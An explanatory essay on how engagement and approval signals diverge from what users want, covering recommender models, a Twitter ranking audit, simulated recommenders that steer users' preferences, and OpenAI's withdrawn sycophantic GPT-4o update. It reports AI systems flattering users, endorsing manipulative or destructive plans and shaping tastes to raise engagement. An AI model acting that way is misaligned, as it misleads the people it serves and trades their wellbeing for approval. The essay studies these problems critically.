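When the dieter marks a comforting answer as helpful, the company that runs the chatbot records another satisfied user. Companies collect far more of these records than any experiment does. ChatGPT alone had about 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025. Most of the records come from what people do, because few people stop to rate anything. In April 2023 Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a post, share it or stay on it for at least two minutes, as Milli, Carroll and colleagues explain in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). This ranking treats a choice as a preference, as Samuelson did.

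The predictions are good enough to change behaviour. In Twitter's own randomised experiments, people spent more time on the platform when the posts they saw were ranked by these predictions than when they were in chronological order. Whether people got more of what they wanted depends on why they spent the extra time there.

### A user with two sets of preferences

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to the host of a party where a guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host can't tell from the nearly empty bowl whether the guest loves crisps and wants more, or hopes the host will take the bowl away.

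Their model gives each user an impulsive self and a considered self. Suppose the dieter watches baking videos in bed. If a video hooks her impulsive self, she goes straight on to the next one. If it doesn't, her considered self decides whether to stop. Her considered self also decides whether to open the app at all, knowing what tends to happen once she does. Four numbers describe her situation:

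- v, the value of each video to her considered self while she still wants to watch, is 3.
- W, the value of what she would otherwise be doing, such as sleeping, is 1.
- q, the chance after each video that she would still like another, is 0.8, so she wants 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 videos on average.
- p is the chance that a video hooks her impulsive self.

Once she has had enough, further videos are worth nothing to her but still cost her sleep. On average she watches p/(1 − p) of these, which gives

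videos per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

satisfaction = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

| Chance that a video hooks her (p) | Videos per visit | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

As the videos become harder to stop watching, the company sees her viewing nearly triple, while her satisfaction falls by nine tenths. Once p exceeds about 0.91, a visit would leave her worse off than no visit, so she deletes the app, and the company sees its keenest viewer suddenly leave.

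The company can't tell how satisfied she is from her average viewing. Suppose it instead finds videos that hold her interest for longer without hooking her, and she wants nine on average. She watches nine and her satisfaction is 18. With the original videos and a p of 0.8, she also watches nine, but her satisfaction is 6.

Hooking her isn't always bad, since the videos that are hardest to stop watching may also be the ones she enjoys most. If the value of a video rises steadily from 3 to 4 as p goes from 0 to 1, she is most satisfied when p is about 0.55. But a company that maximised her viewing would push p to about 0.94, where she gets nothing out of watching.

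Kleinberg and colleagues model a company that wants its users to be happy. The problem arises because the company treats use as evidence of satisfaction, not because it is greedy. The researchers did not fit the model to any real platform. They also count only the considered self's satisfaction, which someone who values impulsive pleasures could dispute.

### The audit of Twitter's ranking

Milli and colleagues tested whether engagement and considered preferences differ in practice. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten posts that the engagement ranking would have shown each person, while hiding them from view. The researchers also collected the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed. The participants then saw both sets in random order. For each post they reported the author's emotions and their own, and whether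 they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter. If the post was political, they also said how it made them feel about their own side and the other side.

The comparison with recent posts accounts for people choosing whom to follow. A user who follows angry accounts will see angry posts under any ranking, so only the extra anger is due to the algorithm. The table gives the differences in units of standard deviation, a measure of how much the recent posts varied.

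| | Engagement ranking compared with recent posts |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 |
| Anger the author expressed, political posts only | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wanted to see posts like it | +0.06 |
| Reader wanted to see posts like it, political posts only | −0.18 |

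Overall, people wanted the posts the algorithm chose slightly more than the recent posts, so engagement carries some information about what they say they want. But the political posts the algorithm chose were angrier, and people said they wanted them less than the posts they would have seen without it.

The readers' judgements of the posts could reflect their own politics, but the researchers had GPT-4 answer the same questions about authors' emotions and hostility, and the results were similar. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. They also answered questions about around twenty posts in a row, which is very different from scrolling.

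Something drew these people to angry posts, much as a dieter is drawn to the fridge, so it is too simple to say that they didn't want to read them. A ranking that predicts this pull has captured part of what moves them. Their survey answers came from a calmer moment, but those answers have weaknesses too, since some people may be reluctant to admit that they enjoy a fight.

### When the system changes the want

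A recommender studied in use may already have changed the desires it is meant to predict, a problem that laboratory studies mostly avoid. A psychologist who offers someone two gambles doesn't usually alter that person's taste for gambling, but a recommender that has chosen a dieter's videos for two years may have helped create her taste for baking videos.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, point out that a system trained to maximise engagement over a long period has an incentive to change its users' tastes. Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because there is more content for them or because people who have them choose more predictably. If a dieter came to want nothing but cake videos, the system could please her every time, so a system rewarded for her clicks next month gains by steering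 her towards cake today, even if nobody designed it to manipulate her.

Carroll and colleagues tested three recommenders on simulated users, whose preferences drifted towards whatever they expected the system to offer. The first aimed to maximise engagement only at the next choice. The second used reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over all ten choices. The third did the same, but its reward also depended on how well its recommendations suited the preferences users started with and those they would have developed if they had seen random recommendations. The researchers scored all three systems on engagement and on how well their recommendations suited each of these two sets of preferences.

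| Recommender | By users' preferences at the time | By their original preferences | By their preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next choice only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement, with the added terms | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender looks best if we ask only whether people liked what they got, but it had no value to them by the standards they started with. The added terms largely prevented this, but reduced engagement by about 30 per cent.

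Carroll and colleagues also trained a program to predict these shifts before anyone deploys a recommender. It learned from records of what users had seen and chosen, then estimated how their preferences would develop under random recommendations, for which it had no data. Its estimates resembled what happened, so it passed the test of modelling. But the users were simulated, and the researchers had given the program the rule by which those users turned preferences into choices. They had also set up the simulation so that a recommender would benefit from steering users.

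Even a perfect forecast of how people's preferences will shift would not show which shifts are bad. A dieter who discovers running through a recommended video has also moved away from her original preferences, perhaps for the better. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that a system should not keep people's tastes from changing, and they offer random recommendations only as a rough approximation of how people would change on their own.

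They wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much of this unwanted influence occurs in practice. The field evidence since then is mixed and mostly concerns politics. Andrew Guess and colleagues changed how Facebook and Instagram ranked posts for some users around the 2020 American election, and found no significant effect on those users' feelings about the opposing party over periods of up to three months. In 2025 Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reported a ten-day experiment with 1,256 people on X. They used a browser extension to move hostile partisan posts up or down the feed, which shifted feelings about the opposing party by a little over two points on a 100-point scale. Such experiments can't detect slower effects on everyone at once, for instance if writers learn to produce the angry posts that a ranking promotes.

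People sometimes want a kind of content before a system recommends it. Studies found that viewers often reached extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, though many people had earlier suspected YouTube's recommendations of leading viewers there step by step.

The best evidence that using something can increase the desire for it comes from a study of habit. In 2022 the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song reported that people they had paid to spend less time on social media for a limited period continued to use it less after the payments stopped. If past use had no effect on their desire to use it, that desire should have returned in full. However, the study concerns how much people use social media and offers little evidence on whether a ranking can give someone a new taste.

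This limits what accurate prediction can show. If a recommender correctly predicts 95 of the dieter's next 100 clicks, it may have learned what she likes, trained her to like what it shows her, or left her little else to click on. To separate these possibilities, a company could switch some users to random recommendations for a month and check whether its old predictions still held. Companies constantly run randomised tests, but tests that record only how long people stay cannot distinguish between these explanations.

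### Flattering chatbots

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT that its own measurements suggested people liked. The version was an update to GPT-4o, then the default model, and OpenAI had finished releasing it on 25 April. Users soon reported that it praised almost any idea. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), they also reported that it supported delusions and destructive plans. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval.

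OpenAI trains its chatbots on several reward signals, each with its own weight. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that one update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

A small change in weights can change which answer training favors. Suppose an honest answer to the dieter scores 1 on the main signal and 0 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering one scores 0.4 and 1. If the thumbs signal has a weight of 0.5, the honest answer has the higher total, 1 to 0.9. If the weight is 0.7, the flattering answer has the higher total, 1.1 to 1, and training makes it more common.

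Before OpenAI released the update, some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But the model did well on the standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI sided with the users and released it. Two days later it changed the model's instructions to reduce the flattery, and the next day it began restoring the previous version. It has since said it will test for sycophancy before each release, and that behaviour problems can block a launch even when the measurements look good.

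OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. That explanation fits a user who approves of an answer tonight and resents it in a month. But OpenAI changed several things at once and published no figures on how much each contributed. The people who complained may also not have been the people who pressed thumbs-up, in which case the episode shows disagreement between users more than conflict within them.

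Controlled experiments give clearer evidence that people like flattery that does them no good. In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues reported that 11 leading language models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, one of which had people discuss a real conflict of their own. In both experiments, participants who talked to a flattering model became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

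In 2025, Steve Rathje and colleagues ran three experiments with 3,285 people and found that they preferred chatbots that agreed with their political views to ones that challenged them. Short conversations with the agreeable chatbots made people more extreme in their views and more certain of them. People also considered the agreeable chatbots unbiased.

A reward model trained on these participants' ratings would learn to reward flattery, and would correctly predict what they liked. It would miss other things many of them presumably wanted, such as staying friends with the person they had quarrelled with. Neither study shows how people felt about the advice months later, so some may have been glad of the support.

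### Surveys, delayed ratings and user controls

Designers can reply that they could simply ask people instead of relying on clicks and thumbs. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a company could ask the dieter how many videos she had meant to watch. If she says five and its records show nine, the four extra videos equal p/(1 − p), so p is 0.8 and the company knows that its videos are hard to stop watching. It could also check whether people who stay longer say they are more satisfied. If satisfaction rises with the length of a visit and then falls, the videos are probably good but hard to leave.

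Surveys produce far less data than clicks, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys mainly to find out where engagement can be trusted. Zero regret would be the wrong goal, since people who never open the app have no regrets about using it.

Milli and colleagues measured what could happen if a platform ranked posts by what people say they want to see. They picked the ten posts each participant most wanted to see from the roughly twenty that person had judged. This selection was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, and it made readers happier. But it was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer posts from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. People's considered preferences therefore included hearing less from people they disagreed with. When the researchers broke ties in favour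 of posts without hostility, the new selection greatly reduced hostile posts without this side effect. These results are limited because the pool of posts was small and half of it came from the engagement ranking.

Designers could also wait before asking users whether they are satisfied. OpenAI said after the GPT-4o episode that it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, but its announcement contained no results. Other researchers have proposed judging recommendations by whether people return to a platform later, on the assumption that returning takes more thought than scrolling. But if using a platform is habit-forming, people may return without much thought.

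Allcott, Gentzkow and Song found that letting people limit their own future screen time substantially reduced their use. They estimated that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use, which supports the idea that a user has two sets of preferences. A limit that someone sets in the morning is direct evidence of what she wants for the evening, which her evening clicks would never reveal. But it only shows the company how much she wants to watch, and she has to know she has a problem to set one.

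### Growth in place of engagement

The philosophical objection to serving whatever people choose is strongest when the choice harms them. Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, notes that a system that inferred a compulsive gambler's wants from his behaviour and served them would enable his gambling. He looks to human carers for alternatives. A parent who limits a child's sweets may be acting for the adult the child will become, or may have a view of what is good for the child regardless of what the child wants. Christian also thinks good care helps people need less of it.

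Lehman (2023), in *Machine Love*, applies a similar idea to machine learning. He proposes systems that support people's growth instead of their engagement, based on four principles from the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm: care for a person's growth, readiness to respond, respect for their own aims, and deepening knowledge of them. Respect is meant to stop the system from improving people against their will.

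He illustrated the problem with a simulated agent that wanders around a grid and tries to meet the psychologist Abraham Maslow's five levels of need in order: bodily needs, safety, belonging, esteem and the fulfilment of its potential. Some squares strongly attracted the agent but met its need for belonging slowly, as an endless social media feed might for a lonely person. The agent spent longer on these squares and seldom reached the higher needs. When a program redesigned the grid to maximise engagement, engagement and the agent's progress rose together at first. Then the program filled the grid with the slow squares, and progress fell. When it redesigned the grid for progress instead, engagement and progress both rose.

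The result follows from how Lehman built the agent, as he more or less says, and he doesn't claim that Maslow's theory is correct. He also tested whether a language model could detect the agent's growth from a written account of its movements, and it roughly could. The experiments involved no people, so they can't show that such a system would detect growth in a person, or that the person would agree with its assessment.

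Engagement data could not settle the question either. Suppose an assistant built on Lehman's principles detected that the dieter watches baking videos mostly when she is lonely, and encouraged her to ring a friend. If this worked, she would use the app less. The company would see the same fall in use if she had found the suggestion intrusive and gone back to snacking.
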